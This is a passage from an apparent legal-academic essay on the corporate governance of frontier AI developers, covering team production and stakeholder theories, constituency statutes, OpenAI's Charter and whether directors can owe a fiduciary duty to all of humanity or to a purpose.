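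A more serious problem with enforcing a duty to "protect the team" is that it gives directors no rule for dividing the gains. Suppose a developer has $10 billion to share. To stay, its researchers need $3 billion, its cloud supplier $2 billion and its investors $1 billion. The directors could give the other $4 billion to any of them, or spend it on safety tests, and the team would stay together. Blair and Stout conceded that the shares needn't be equal or fair, and that political power inside the company may decide them.

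Blair and Stout left the division of gains open because people would slack off, for the reason Holmström gave, if the law fixed everyone's share in advance. But without any rule, a judge can't say that directors divided the gains wrongly, so courts can enforce only something like a ban on stealing. For anything beyond that, Blair and Stout relied on directors' concern for their reputations and jobs, and on social norms of trust.

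Blair and Stout hoped their model would become the standard way to think about corporate law, an idea Cheffins (2014) criticized in *The Team Production Model as a Paradigm*. Bratton, who admires the theory, thinks it never became standard because most corporate law scholars care most about holding managers accountable, whereas Blair and Stout thought markets and existing law already did this well enough. The concern about accountability is stronger for companies whose mistakes could hurt people who never dealt with them.

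### Who is on the team at an AI developer

Blair and Stout's own limit on their theory excludes Meta, because Zuckerberg controls it, and OpenAI, because its Foundation appoints the board. Anthropic is harder to classify. Neither its investors nor its staff choose the majority of its directors, so that majority could in principle mediate between them, but the trust that elects it has its own mission. The theory can still help show who would have a claim if these companies' directors owed their duties to the team.

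Investors clearly qualify, since they can't recover money spent on training a model that fails. Cloud and chip suppliers qualify to the extent that they build capacity for one developer that they couldn't easily sell to another, though large suppliers can also negotiate detailed contracts. Researchers are a less certain case because, although they know a great deal about their employer's models and methods, rivals will pay highly for most of their skills. A researcher who could soon earn the same at a rival has little that needs a board's protection, apart from unvested shares.

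Directors would be somewhat more careful if they counted the whole team's losses instead of only the shareholders'. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. If its staff and suppliers would lose $500 billion on top of the shareholders' $1 trillion, the team's expected loss is $15 billion instead of $10 billion. That still doesn't justify spending $30 billion on precautions, because most of the damage falls on people outside the team.

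### When the team wants more risk

Employees and suppliers often want a company to be cautious, because they lose their jobs or go unpaid if it fails and gain little if it does very well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that payment in shares reverses this preference at AI developers. It calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they have a large stake in future profits and provide something the company can't do without.

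Suppose that releasing a model now, without more tests, has a 10 percent chance of destroying the company and a 90 percent chance of doubling its value. An engineer who earns only a salary has a reason to object, but one with $5 million of stock would have an average of $9 million after the release and may want to go ahead.

OpenAI's employees had a financial stake in the company. In February 2024 it completed a deal that let them sell shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft was also an investor and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that the company's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them,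 and Altman returned within days.

The chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders, then gave shares to employees and suppliers who had far more power to hurt the company by leaving. The chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI is speculative, and some employees may have wanted Altman back for non-financial reasons. Still, whatever their motives, a board can't easily resist people who can close the company by quitting.

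Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI is awkward for the team production theory. Blair and Stout wanted directors to keep every important member content enough to stay. By that standard the board was probably right to reinstate him, since the team was about to break up, even if the directors had fired him for excellent safety reasons. The theory also gives the most weight to people who can credibly threaten to leave. At an AI developer these may be the people whose skills are easiest to take elsewhere, and they need the board's protection least.

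Changes to pay might help. The Harvard chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. It favors having an outside body such as Anthropic's trust measure the results, because a board that had drifted from the company's mission could manipulate them. But some dangers take much longer than three years to appear, and few researchers would accept pay that arrived a decade late. A developer could also pay employees in cash raised through unusual debt, such as loans that turn into shares if the developer abandons its mission, but it would first have to find enough lenders who cared about that mission.

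### Whether the public is on the team

Blair and Stout were willing to count a local community as a member of the team. A town that builds roads and a substation for one developer's data center could therefore be a member, because it can't get that money back if the developer leaves. The general public, which supplies much of what goes into an AI model and bears much of the risk, is a harder case.

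People's most direct contribution to a model is probably their writing. As in team production, nobody can say how much of the model's value came from a particular essay or forum post. But Blair and Stout, in *Team Production in Business Organizations*, define a team-specific input as one with a significantly higher value when the team uses it. Text doesn't fit that definition, because its author still has it after a developer copies it, and every other developer can use it too. Writers might publish less if they feel exploited, but that would hurt all developers, so no single board has much reason to prevent it.

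Taxpayers have a similar problem. They paid for much of the research behind modern AI and can't get the money back. But they invested in knowledge that anyone could use, not in one company, and governments can collect a return by taxing all the companies that profit from it.

The best argument for including the public in the team is that they bear much of the risk. Blair argued in earlier work that shareholders are not the only residual claimants, because other people also stand to lose what they have put into a company. In the $1 trillion example, people other than the shareholders bear $9 trillion of the damage, and most of them are strangers to the company. It seems odd to count someone who holds a single share as a member of the team but not someone who might die in the accident.

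By Blair and Stout's reasoning, a board protects its engineers because engineers who expect bad treatment will hold back effort or leave, and the whole team then loses. That reason doesn't apply to the public, who never chose to bear the risk and can't withdraw from it. A developer that treats them carelessly may therefore lose nothing it needs. Members of the public can vote for strict regulation or block a data center, which gives directors some reason to listen. But this favors well-organized groups in countries with responsive governments, who may not be the people in most danger.

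People who never agreed to a risk arguably deserve more protection than investors who chose it. That argument is about fairness, but Blair and Stout deliberately based their theory on economic efficiency alone.

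## Duties to all stakeholders

Stakeholder theory is the view that directors should serve all the groups a company affects, each for its own sake. A stranger who might die in an AI accident therefore counts, even if they have contributed nothing to the company. Getting directors to act on this view is hard. Many American states have let directors favor stakeholders since the 1980s, but the most detailed study of company sales under those laws found that directors almost never did.

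### Where the idea came from

In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. Merrick Dodd, a professor at Harvard, replied the next year that a company has "a social service as well as a profit-making function." Dodd thought that the public was coming to expect managers to look after employees and customers too, and that some executives already saw their job that way.

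Berle feared that managers without a strict duty to shareholders would answer to nobody. He opposed abandoning that duty until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else." In 1954 he accepted that Dodd's view had prevailed in practice, but stakeholder theorists still struggle to supply the scheme Berle asked for.

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman popularized the word "stakeholder" in *Strategic Management* (1984). He defined it as any group that can affect an organization's pursuit of its goals or is affected by that pursuit. Freeman was advising managers on strategy, and paying attention to groups that can affect the organization is good business. A chip supplier can halt an AI developer's work, so the developer's managers will pay attention to it even without a duty to do so. But someone in a distant village who might die in an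 epidemic started with a model's help has no power over the developer, so any reason for directors to care about that person has to be a moral one.

Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston made a similar distinction in 1995, separating three claims made by stakeholder theorists. The descriptive claim is that managers balance the interests of several groups. The instrumental claim is that companies do better when they treat those groups well, and the normative claim is that the groups' interests matter in themselves. Donaldson and Preston thought the theory rested on the normative claim. A board with proof that kindness to employees raises profits still wouldn't know what it owes them when kindness is expensive.

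### Whether stakeholders count when it costs money

Legal scholars mostly argue about the instrumental and normative claims. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue that the instrumental version, which its supporters often call "enlightened shareholder value," is no different from shareholder primacy. Both views approve of treating stakeholders well only when it raises the long-term value of the shares. Even Friedman did not object to a company improving its town if that helped it recruit.

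Bebchuk and Tallarita call the other version "pluralistic" because directors weigh several separate ends against each other. Only this version can require a company to give up profit for safety. In the earlier example of the $1 trillion company, precautions costing $30 billion would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident, saving shareholders an expected $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. To justify the precautions, a board that follows the instrumental version needs to find another $20 billion of benefit to shareholders, perhaps from a better reputation. A pluralistic board can count the other people's losses. It should buy the precautions if it values each dollar of those losses at 23 cents or more, because 23 percent of $90 billion is slightly more than the missing $20 billion.

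### What the law permits and requires

American state legislatures passed "constituency statutes" mainly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when hostile takeovers were common and both managers and unions wanted protection from them. These statutes let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita counted 32 in force at the end of 2019. Nearly all mention employees and customers, 22 mention local communities, 13 mention society, and only two mention the environment. Almost half also let directors consider any other group or factor they think relevant.

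Delaware has no constituency statute, so Alphabet's and Meta's directors can't rely on one. Texas has one, which covers society and the environment but not employees. The directors of SpaceX, which owns xAI, therefore have explicit legal permission to consider the public. But constituency statutes don't require directors to consider stakeholders, and they don't give stakeholders a right to sue.

In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members," meaning its shareholders. They must also "have regard" to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. Directors who ignore these groups breach the duty, but they may side with the shareholders after considering the others carefully. If a company's constitution sets other purposes, its directors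 must pursue those instead. An AI developer could therefore put safety ahead of profit by writing that purpose into its constitution.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). Investors led by a teachers' pension fund had agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about C$52 billion. Shareholders would get roughly 40 percent more than the market price, but Bell Canada would have to guarantee about C$30 billion of new debt, and its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value on average. The bondholders sued under a Canadian remedy for unfair treatment by a company.

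The bondholders lost. The court held that directors owe their fiduciary duty to the corporation alone, that they must treat the people they affect fairly, and that no group's interests automatically come first. The directors had considered the bondholders' interests and promised to honor their contracts, and the bondholders could reasonably expect no more than that. In 2019 Canada's parliament added to the statute a list of interests that directors "may consider," including those of employees, consumers and the environment. So Canadian directors have more freedom than British ones to put other groups ahead of shareholders. But directors who owe their duty to the corporation must still decide for themselves how much each group matters.

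Directors of American public benefit corporations, by contrast, must give stakeholders some weight, although the law doesn't fix how much.

### Jensen's objection

In 2001 Michael Jensen argued that a company with several goals and no stated trade-off between them has no goal. Suppose a developer can release a model now, in one month or in three. Its users want the model now, and the people it might endanger want the full three months of testing. A director who must consider both groups, but isn't told how to weigh them, can rule out a date only if another date is better for both groups. No date can be ruled out this way, so the director can pick any of the three and claim to have followed the rule. Jensen thought that self-interested managers liked stakeholder theory for this reason.

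Michael Jensen wanted managers to maximize the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt. But he acknowledged that this is best for society only when the company has no monopoly and doesn't impose costs on outsiders. Like Friedman, he left those problems to governments.

Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor of management, thinks critics make too much of the difficulty. Mayer (2020) points out in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* that people weigh unlike values every day without putting a price on them. Boards that serve only shareholders do this too, because some shareholders want money soon while others can wait, and they differ in how much risk they will accept. Similarly, a judge deciding where a child should live has to compare safety, stability and affection, though no statute sets their relative worth.

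Mayer also describes a choice between a policy that would hugely benefit employees, communities or the environment and one that would bring them no benefit but would earn shareholders one dollar more. A director who must maximize shareholder value has to choose the second. Mayer is right that a clear rule can lead to a terrible decision.

His reply works best when one side has much more at stake than the other. In the $1 trillion example, directors don't need to know exactly how much strangers matter, because counting their losses at anything from 23 cents on the dollar upward gives the same answer. But the 1 percent chance of an accident is a guess. If a board that wanted to release its model put the chance at 0.1 percent, the expected loss to everyone together would be only $10 billion, and the precautions would look wasteful even if strangers counted in full. Judges have to give reasons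 that a higher court can examine, but directors rarely do because of the business judgment rule.

Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that hard choices are no reason to reject stakeholder theory. They argue that everything then depends on how directors use their discretion, and they set out to measure that.

### What directors did with their freedom

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined every sale they could find between 2000 and 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a public company covered by a constituency statute for at least $50 million. They found 110, in 17 states. Private equity firms borrow heavily to buy companies, which gives them strong reasons to cut costs. One study cited in the paper found that employment at public companies fell by 13 percent in the two years after such a buyout, relative to similar companies. Directors who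 were willing to bargain for their employees therefore had good reason to do so in these sales.

The directors did bargain with the buyers. Talks lasted more than six months on average, and the terms improved during them in 78 percent of the sales. The study used the sale agreements and the documents sent to shareholders to examine who benefited.

| Group | What the sale agreements gave them |
|---|---|
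| Shareholders | An average of 30 percent more than the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of about $8 million per company, shared among them, on top of payment for shares they already owned |
| Employees | Some limit on layoffs in no more than five sales; a promise to maintain the pay and benefits of those who stayed, usually for a year, in 68 percent |
| Customers | A promise in one sale to keep to the existing privacy policy |
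| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8 percent of sales, and to continue local investment or giving in 4 percent |
| Environment | Nothing |

Even these promises were weak. In 94 percent of the sales, the agreement barred outsiders, including employees, from enforcing it. The buyers of Heinz, the ketchup maker, pledged to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives received about $179 million in addition to the money for their shares.

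Bebchuk and colleagues tested several possible excuses for directors who sold their companies without protecting stakeholders. Fear that a court would follow *Revlon* and make them take the highest price is an unlikely explanation, because 58 of the companies came from states whose courts had rejected *Revlon*, and 95 percent of those sales had no limits on layoffs either. Fear that shareholders would vote the deal down is also unlikely to explain it. In 30 sales, the premium was above 25 percent and more than 70 percent of all shares supported the deal, so directors could probably have given up a little of the price. Only two of these sales included any protection, and one of those covered just 25 named employees. Sales from 2017 to 2019, when executives were talking a lot about stakeholders, looked much the same. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that directors had no incentive to help stakeholders,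 since better terms for employees could only lower the price that directors and shareholders received.

The study covers only completed sales, so it would miss a board that turned a buyer away to protect its workforce. The study argues that such a board could have made the sale and negotiated protections. That seems right for most deals, but not for one where the buyer's whole plan was to cut jobs.

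A sale is also unusual because many of the directors are about to leave. The statutes do seem to have had some effect at companies that carry on, which need their employees' goodwill. In *Impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation*, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) compared companies in states that adopted constituency statutes with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. Companies under the new statutes produced more patents, and other inventors cited each patent at least 6.3 percent more often, according to MIT News. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance*, which used the same method, found that sales grew 1.7 percent faster.

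These results suggest that directors changed how they ran their companies. But more patents and faster sales growth also benefit shareholders, so the results support the instrumental version of the theory and don't show directors giving up profit. MIT News also connects the extra innovation to a greater willingness to take risks, which is not what the public most needs from an AI developer.

Some supporters of stakeholder theory, including Mayer and Strine, think the statutes failed because they were optional. A duty to consider stakeholders might gradually change what directors expect of themselves and each other. Bebchuk and Tallarita report that mandatory rules did no better, but their evidence on this is thin. Connecticut, which had a mandatory rule until 2010, accounts for only two of the 110 sales.

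William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali reply in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021) that business leaders neglect the rest of society because the present system forces them to focus on share prices. Their argument largely agrees with Bebchuk and Tallarita's about incentives, and suggests that who appoints and pays directors matters more than the wording of their duty. Investors don't choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic. Evidence from ordinary companies may therefore understate how well these directors would serve other stakeholders, unless the "superstakeholders" described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* push as hard for profit as ordinary shareholders do.

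### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders. Newspapers treated it as a break with decades of shareholder primacy. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a chief executive who meant to change a company's purpose would ask the board first, so they asked 173 of the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and one said the board had.

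Most companies didn't answer, but those with board approval had no obvious reason to keep quiet. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, didn't dispute the finding. He told the *Financial Times* that most of the signers believed they already ran their companies this way, so they had no need to ask their boards. That is a fair reason for not asking, but it means the statement promised little that was new. His defense is also less convincing because Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?*, found no evidence that the companies treated stakeholders unusually well, either before or after they signed.

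Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that such promises make new laws seem less urgent. For example, a developer could tell legislators that they don't need to require safety tests because its directors already look after the public. Kovvali denies that reformers face a "stark choice" between better corporate governance and better regulation. He was answering scholars including Gatti and Ondersma, who still think, in *The perils of a stakeholderist corporate law reform* (2023), that changing corporate law to favor stakeholders is a mistake.

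### Who the stakeholders of an AI developer are

Users are the easiest group to include, since nearly every constituency statute already mentions customers. But users don't all want the same thing. A programmer may want a powerful model as soon as possible with few restrictions, while the parents of a lonely teenager who talks to it every night may want more restrictions.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are a harder case. A translator whose clients switch to a chatbot may never have dealt with the company that made it. Mayer says directors should take account of the harm they do to competitors' workers. But almost every successful product takes business from somebody, and people who need translations gain from cheaper ones. Donaldson and Preston didn't normally count competitors as stakeholders. A board could reasonably help displaced workers retrain and still give their loss of customers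 much less weight than a physical injury.

Twelve of the constituency statutes mention the economy of the state or the nation, but none of the statutes singles out people in other countries. Bebchuk and Tallarita say there is no clear answer to whether directors should consider, for example, a company's pollution abroad. Mayer answers "yes, of course." He is surely right about the worst AI risks, because a virus that someone designed with a model's help could kill people in countries where the developer has never sold anything.

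Counting people who aren't yet born can reverse a decision. Suppose that delaying a model for a year would hold up medical research that would have saved a million lives, but would also cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves 800,000 of them on average, so a board that counts only living people should release the model. If it also counts just over two billion future people equally, it should wait. Far more people than that might live in the future, so they would outweigh everyone alive in almost any decision that affected the risk of extinction. No constituency statute specifies whether directors should count future people.

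Limiting stakeholders to people who deal with the company would avoid these problems, but it would leave out most of the potential victims. It might be better to include everyone on whom the company imposes a serious risk without their consent. That group might be the residents of one valley if the company runs a chemical plant, but it is all of humanity if the company's models might contribute to a global catastrophe. The theory need not count everyone as a stakeholder in ordinary decisions, such as what to charge or where to open an office, because those affect far fewer people.

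Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic aim to benefit society as a whole, not just traditional stakeholders such as employees and suppliers. Fried and Reiter argue that a company can't use incentives to make anyone pursue this goal because, unlike profit, it is too open-ended. A board could reward narrower achievements, such as passing a set of safety tests, but it would first have to decide which tests mattered most to humanity.

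## Whether a duty can be owed to all of humanity

OpenAI has promised to do more than consider everyone it affects. It wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It added that it expected to need a lot of money but would try to keep conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders from compromising broad benefit. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without shareholders, so the promise took nothing away from investors. Today, employees and outside investors own about three-quarters of the company that publishes the Charter.

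Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty to all of humanity could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all," and compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for years and then orders a steak. The friend has broken no law because the commitment was only moral, and the commitment in OpenAI's Charter may be only moral too.

Doubts about whether a duty can be owed to all of humanity raise three separate questions: whether such a duty makes sense, whether it would help a director decide anything, and whether anyone could enforce it. The answers can differ. For example, a duty to be kind to one's children makes sense and guides many parents, although courts enforce very little of it.

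### Whether the Charter binds OpenAI

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) committed the new public benefit corporation to publishing the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got."

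People disagree about how much legal force the Charter has. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the notes to a podcast interview, describes it as "binding." But the campaign Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's most demanding promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. Under that promise, if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

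The same reasoning applies to the sentence about humanity. If OpenAI took the Charter down, California could sue for breach of the agreement, but it would have a much harder time proving that OpenAI had violated a principle the agreement merely mentions.

OpenAI also seems to rely on the Charter less than it did. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but left out the fiduciary duty. Euronews (2026) treated the post as a new version of the 2018 principles. By June, OpenAI (2026) was telling policymakers that Altman's five principles guided its work.

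Another part of the California agreement comes closer to creating a legal duty to humanity. It says that the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries." Since the mission is to benefit all of humanity, those beneficiaries could be everyone. A separate clause requires the company's own directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Whether a duty like this can work therefore matters in practice.

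### Who could enforce it

According to Latsonas, Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole." Humanity as a whole, however, can't file a lawsuit or fire a director.

English judges dealt with a similar problem in *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives sued. The bishop didn't claim the money for himself. Sir William Grant held that the trust was invalid and the money should go to the relatives, and Lord Eldon upheld the decision the next year. Grant reasoned that there must be somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance." If the bishop had spent the money badly, nobody could have shown a court that they should have received it.

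The beneficiary principle requires a private trust to have identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce it. A private trust for "humanity" would almost certainly fail this test. Every living person is identifiable in theory, but none could show a court what the trust entitled them to receive.

Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule because a public official, usually the attorney general, can enforce them. Miller and Gold (2015) point out in *Fiduciary Governance* that a charitable trust can even fail if it turns out to be for particular people. Charities can also long outlast the people they first helped. The trust behind the King's School in Canterbury, England, has survived for well over a thousand years.

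Grant would have upheld Cracherode's gift if she had limited it to charity. "Benevolence and liberality" was too broad because it could include a generous present to a rich friend. A Virginia court made the same distinction in 1951, when it struck down a trust that would have given young schoolchildren money just before their Easter and Christmas holidays, which the judges thought was kind but not charitable. "Benefiting humanity" is also broader than charity, because a company can do it by selling cheap, useful phones. But the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, so trust rules don't apply to it directly, and its certificate of incorporation also rules out private gain.

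The beneficiary principle doesn't prevent a charity from having a duty to benefit humanity, because a public official can enforce that duty. The duty would be much weaker at an ordinary company. If Meta's directors announced that they owed their duties to humanity, no attorney general would gain the power to supervise the company as a charity.

The officials who supervise OpenAI also don't represent everyone it is supposed to serve. The California attorney general made the 2025 agreement on behalf of the people of California, and it includes a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. People in Lagos or Jakarta are part of humanity too, but they cannot vote for the official who would have to bring the case.

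### Whose interests come first

Trustees often serve several people who want different things. Suppose a man leaves $1 million in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the capital to his children after she dies. Bonds that pay high interest would suit the widow, while shares that pay little now but grow would suit the children. The law requires the trustee to be even-handed, which usually means choosing a mix that gives the widow a reasonable income and preserves the value of the capital. The trustee can do this because the will specifies what the widow and children each get. If the will had left the money only "for my family", the trustee would have no way to tell a fair mix from an unfair one.

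No document specifies each person's share in the benefits of AI. In the earlier example, delaying a model for a year would cause a million deaths by holding up medical research, but save 800,000 lives on average by making extinction less likely. Very sick people would probably want the model released, while many healthy people would probably rather wait. Treating everyone equally doesn't settle whether to release it. A board that counts every living person's life equally should release the model, but one that gives every person an equal say may have to wait, because healthy people outnumber the sick.

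A duty to people with conflicting interests can still rule some actions out. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018) argues that a government's action is legitimate only if it can be understood as done on behalf of the people subject to it. Torture fails this test because nobody can plausibly claim to torture a person on that person's behalf. Health warnings on cigarette packets pass, even though they limit the seller's freedom of expression. Seth Davis, a law professor, objected that the idea of a fiduciary can't settle hard questions in international law by itself. Fox-Decent and Criddle replied that they had never claimed it could, and that their conclusions also depend on principles against dominating people or using them as mere tools.

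For an AI developer, a similar test would forbid helping a small group seize power over everyone else. It would probably also forbid hiding a known danger from the people exposed to it. OpenAI's Charter makes a related promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." These limits are important, but they wouldn't help a board decide whether to spend one more month or three on safety tests.

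### Who gave the company this power

Humanity never chose OpenAI's directors, but that alone doesn't stop them from being its fiduciaries. Children don't choose their parents, and heirs usually don't choose their trustees. Miller and Gold trace a trustee's powers to the person who set up the trust, and a parent's to the law. In both cases, the power came from a source with the right to grant it. OpenAI's founders and donors could commit their own money and work to the benefit of humanity, but they had no right to let anyone take risks with strangers' lives.

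The most developed account of how anyone could be a fiduciary for all of humanity is about states. *Fiduciaries of humanity* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) argues that a state's authority comes from its responsibility to protect its people's human rights. The argument starts from the principle that nobody may dictate terms to an equal, even reasonably and in good faith. A state can keep people from dictating terms to each other by governing everyone under common rules. But a state can also abuse people, so international law grants it public powers only on condition that it uses them on behalf of everyone subject to them.

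Criddle and Fox-Decent think states have duties to foreigners too. International law divides the earth's surface among states. If every state could turn refugees away, a refugee would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could claim that territory had been divided on her behalf. They conclude that states hold their territory partly as fiduciaries of humanity, and must not send refugees back to danger.

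Someone could make a similar argument about AI. A person who wants nothing to do with AI companies still can't move somewhere an engineered pandemic wouldn't reach them. Fox-Decent and Criddle also accept that institutions other than states can have authority under international law. They say a fiduciary relationship arises when one party holds "entrusted power" over another's interests.

It is hard to describe a frontier AI company's power over humanity as "entrusted." International law recognizes states and gives them their powers, but no comparable rule lets a company decide what risks humanity should run. By Criddle and Fox-Decent's own principle, a company that makes this decision alone is dictating terms to its equals, and good intentions don't excuse it. They also object to arbitrary power over others even if its holder never abuses it.

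States also tend to justify their actions to each other. Fox-Decent and Criddle cite the law professor Chimène Keitner, who studied how states defended their use of force in Kosovo, Iraq, Crimea and Syria. The states felt they had to offer legal reasons, even when those reasons were poor. AI developers publish safety reports, but few people expect them to justify each release to every country it might endanger.

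So the argument about states doesn't give a private company the authority to act for humanity, but the company may still owe humanity duties. Under trust law, someone who takes charge of trust property without being appointed has the same duties as a proper trustee. For example, a person who starts managing an orphan's inheritance uninvited is still liable for careless losses. Similarly, a developer with power over everyone might owe everyone care and loyalty without having any right to make large decisions for them.

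A duty of this kind would mostly require restraint. On the biggest questions, the developer would publish its evidence and leave the choice to governments. Altman's 2026 principles are easier to reconcile with this than the Charter's claim of a fiduciary duty to humanity. Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone.

### People who aren't born yet

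"Humanity" presumably includes future people, who can't vote, sue or tell a board what they want. The law already handles a small version of this problem. A grandmother can leave money in trust for grandchildren who don't exist yet, and a court can appoint someone to represent them in a dispute. But traditionally, the trust's terms had to guarantee that its beneficiaries would be identified within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began.

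Directors can't consult future people, but this matters less when those people's basic interests are obvious. A trustee holding money for an unborn grandchild doesn't need to ask to know that the grandchild wouldn't want it stolen. Future people will almost certainly prefer a livable planet and a government they can remove, so directors could take those preferences into account.

A decision's harm to particular future people is harder to explain if the decision also determines who they will be. Suppose a developer delays an important technology by a year. Some people will change jobs, move to different cities and have children at different times, and after a century or two the world's population may consist of entirely different individuals. People born long after a reckless release couldn't say that caution would have made them better off, because with caution they would never have existed.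 The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Extinction raises a related problem. If a duty is owed only to people who exist at some time, causing extinction can't breach it toward the people who would otherwise have lived later, because they will never exist.

Charities avoid much of this difficulty because they don't have to identify individual beneficiaries. Miller and Gold note that Congress created the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation in 1984 to conserve natural resources for "present and future generations of Americans." Its directors can protect a river without determining who will benefit from it.

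### Serving a purpose instead of people

Miller and Gold argue that many fiduciaries don't serve particular people. A lawyer needs a client, but the trustees of a charity that promotes literacy can do their job without knowing who will learn to read. Miller and Gold therefore define a fiduciary as someone with discretionary power to pursue either another person's significant interests or "an abstract other-regarding purpose." When fiduciaries serve a purpose, they write, "everyone in general, but no one in particular" can expect to benefit. The law still binds these fiduciaries, but no individual has a personal right to make them perform.

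Governments have used the same arrangement. The United States set up companies to supply its forces in both world wars, and dissolved many of them once the fighting ended and their purpose was gone. Miller and Gold think the arrangement can exist in ordinary business too. In 1989 the directors of Time, the magazine publisher, rejected a takeover bid from Paramount and went ahead with a deal with Warner, partly to protect Time's journalistic integrity. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Miller and Gold acknowledge that the directors may have expected the Warner deal to pay better, or wanted to keep their jobs. But the directors may also have felt bound by the company's journalistic purpose.

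Under this approach, OpenAI's directors would be loyal to the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but would not owe a duty to humanity itself.

| | Duty to humanity | Duty to the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a personal right to performance | Every person, perhaps including the unborn | Nobody |
| Who can enforce it | Unclear | Whoever the law appoints, such as an attorney general |
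| Who can create it | Humanity, or a law that speaks for it | The people who found and fund the organization |
| What directors need to know | How much each person's interests count | Which option best serves the purpose |
| What counts as disloyalty | Favoring themselves or some people unfairly | Pursuing a different end, such as revenue |

The change in what counts as disloyalty may be the most useful in practice. A judge can often tell from emails and minutes why directors acted, even when she can't tell whether they made the right choice. For example, directors who owe their loyalty to the purpose would be disloyal if they released a model early because a fundraising round was about to close, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

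A duty to the purpose also makes sense of OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is about to build AGI safely. Directors loyal to the company would find it hard to justify giving up its market position. But OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it, so directors loyal to the mission could help the rival without breaching their duty.

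The objection about authority still applies after this change. Founders can commit their own resources to a purpose, but a good purpose gives them no extra right to endanger strangers. A medical charity that wanted to test a dangerous virus in the middle of a city would still need permission from someone other than its donors.

It is also easier to change the purpose a duty serves than the person it is owed to. When a charity's purpose becomes impossible, a court can openly redirect its money to a similar one. Miller and Gold mention a nineteenth-century trust for retired horses that had pulled fire wagons and streetcars, a purpose that could no longer be carried out in the twentieth century.

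Organizations can also reword their own purposes. Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, noticed that OpenAI's 2024 tax filing dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which had earlier described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The change may have had little legal effect, because a mission statement on a tax form has less legal weight than a certificate of incorporation. But a duty owed to a purpose has no beneficiary who can complain when a protection like this is removed, so somebody else has to notice the change and object.

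### What the purpose leaves open

Even directors who care only about the purpose would have to decide what "benefits all of humanity" means. If every person has to benefit, they could never release a model that helped billions but put one translator out of work. If humanity only has to benefit on the whole, a large enough gain for some people could justify terrible harm to others.

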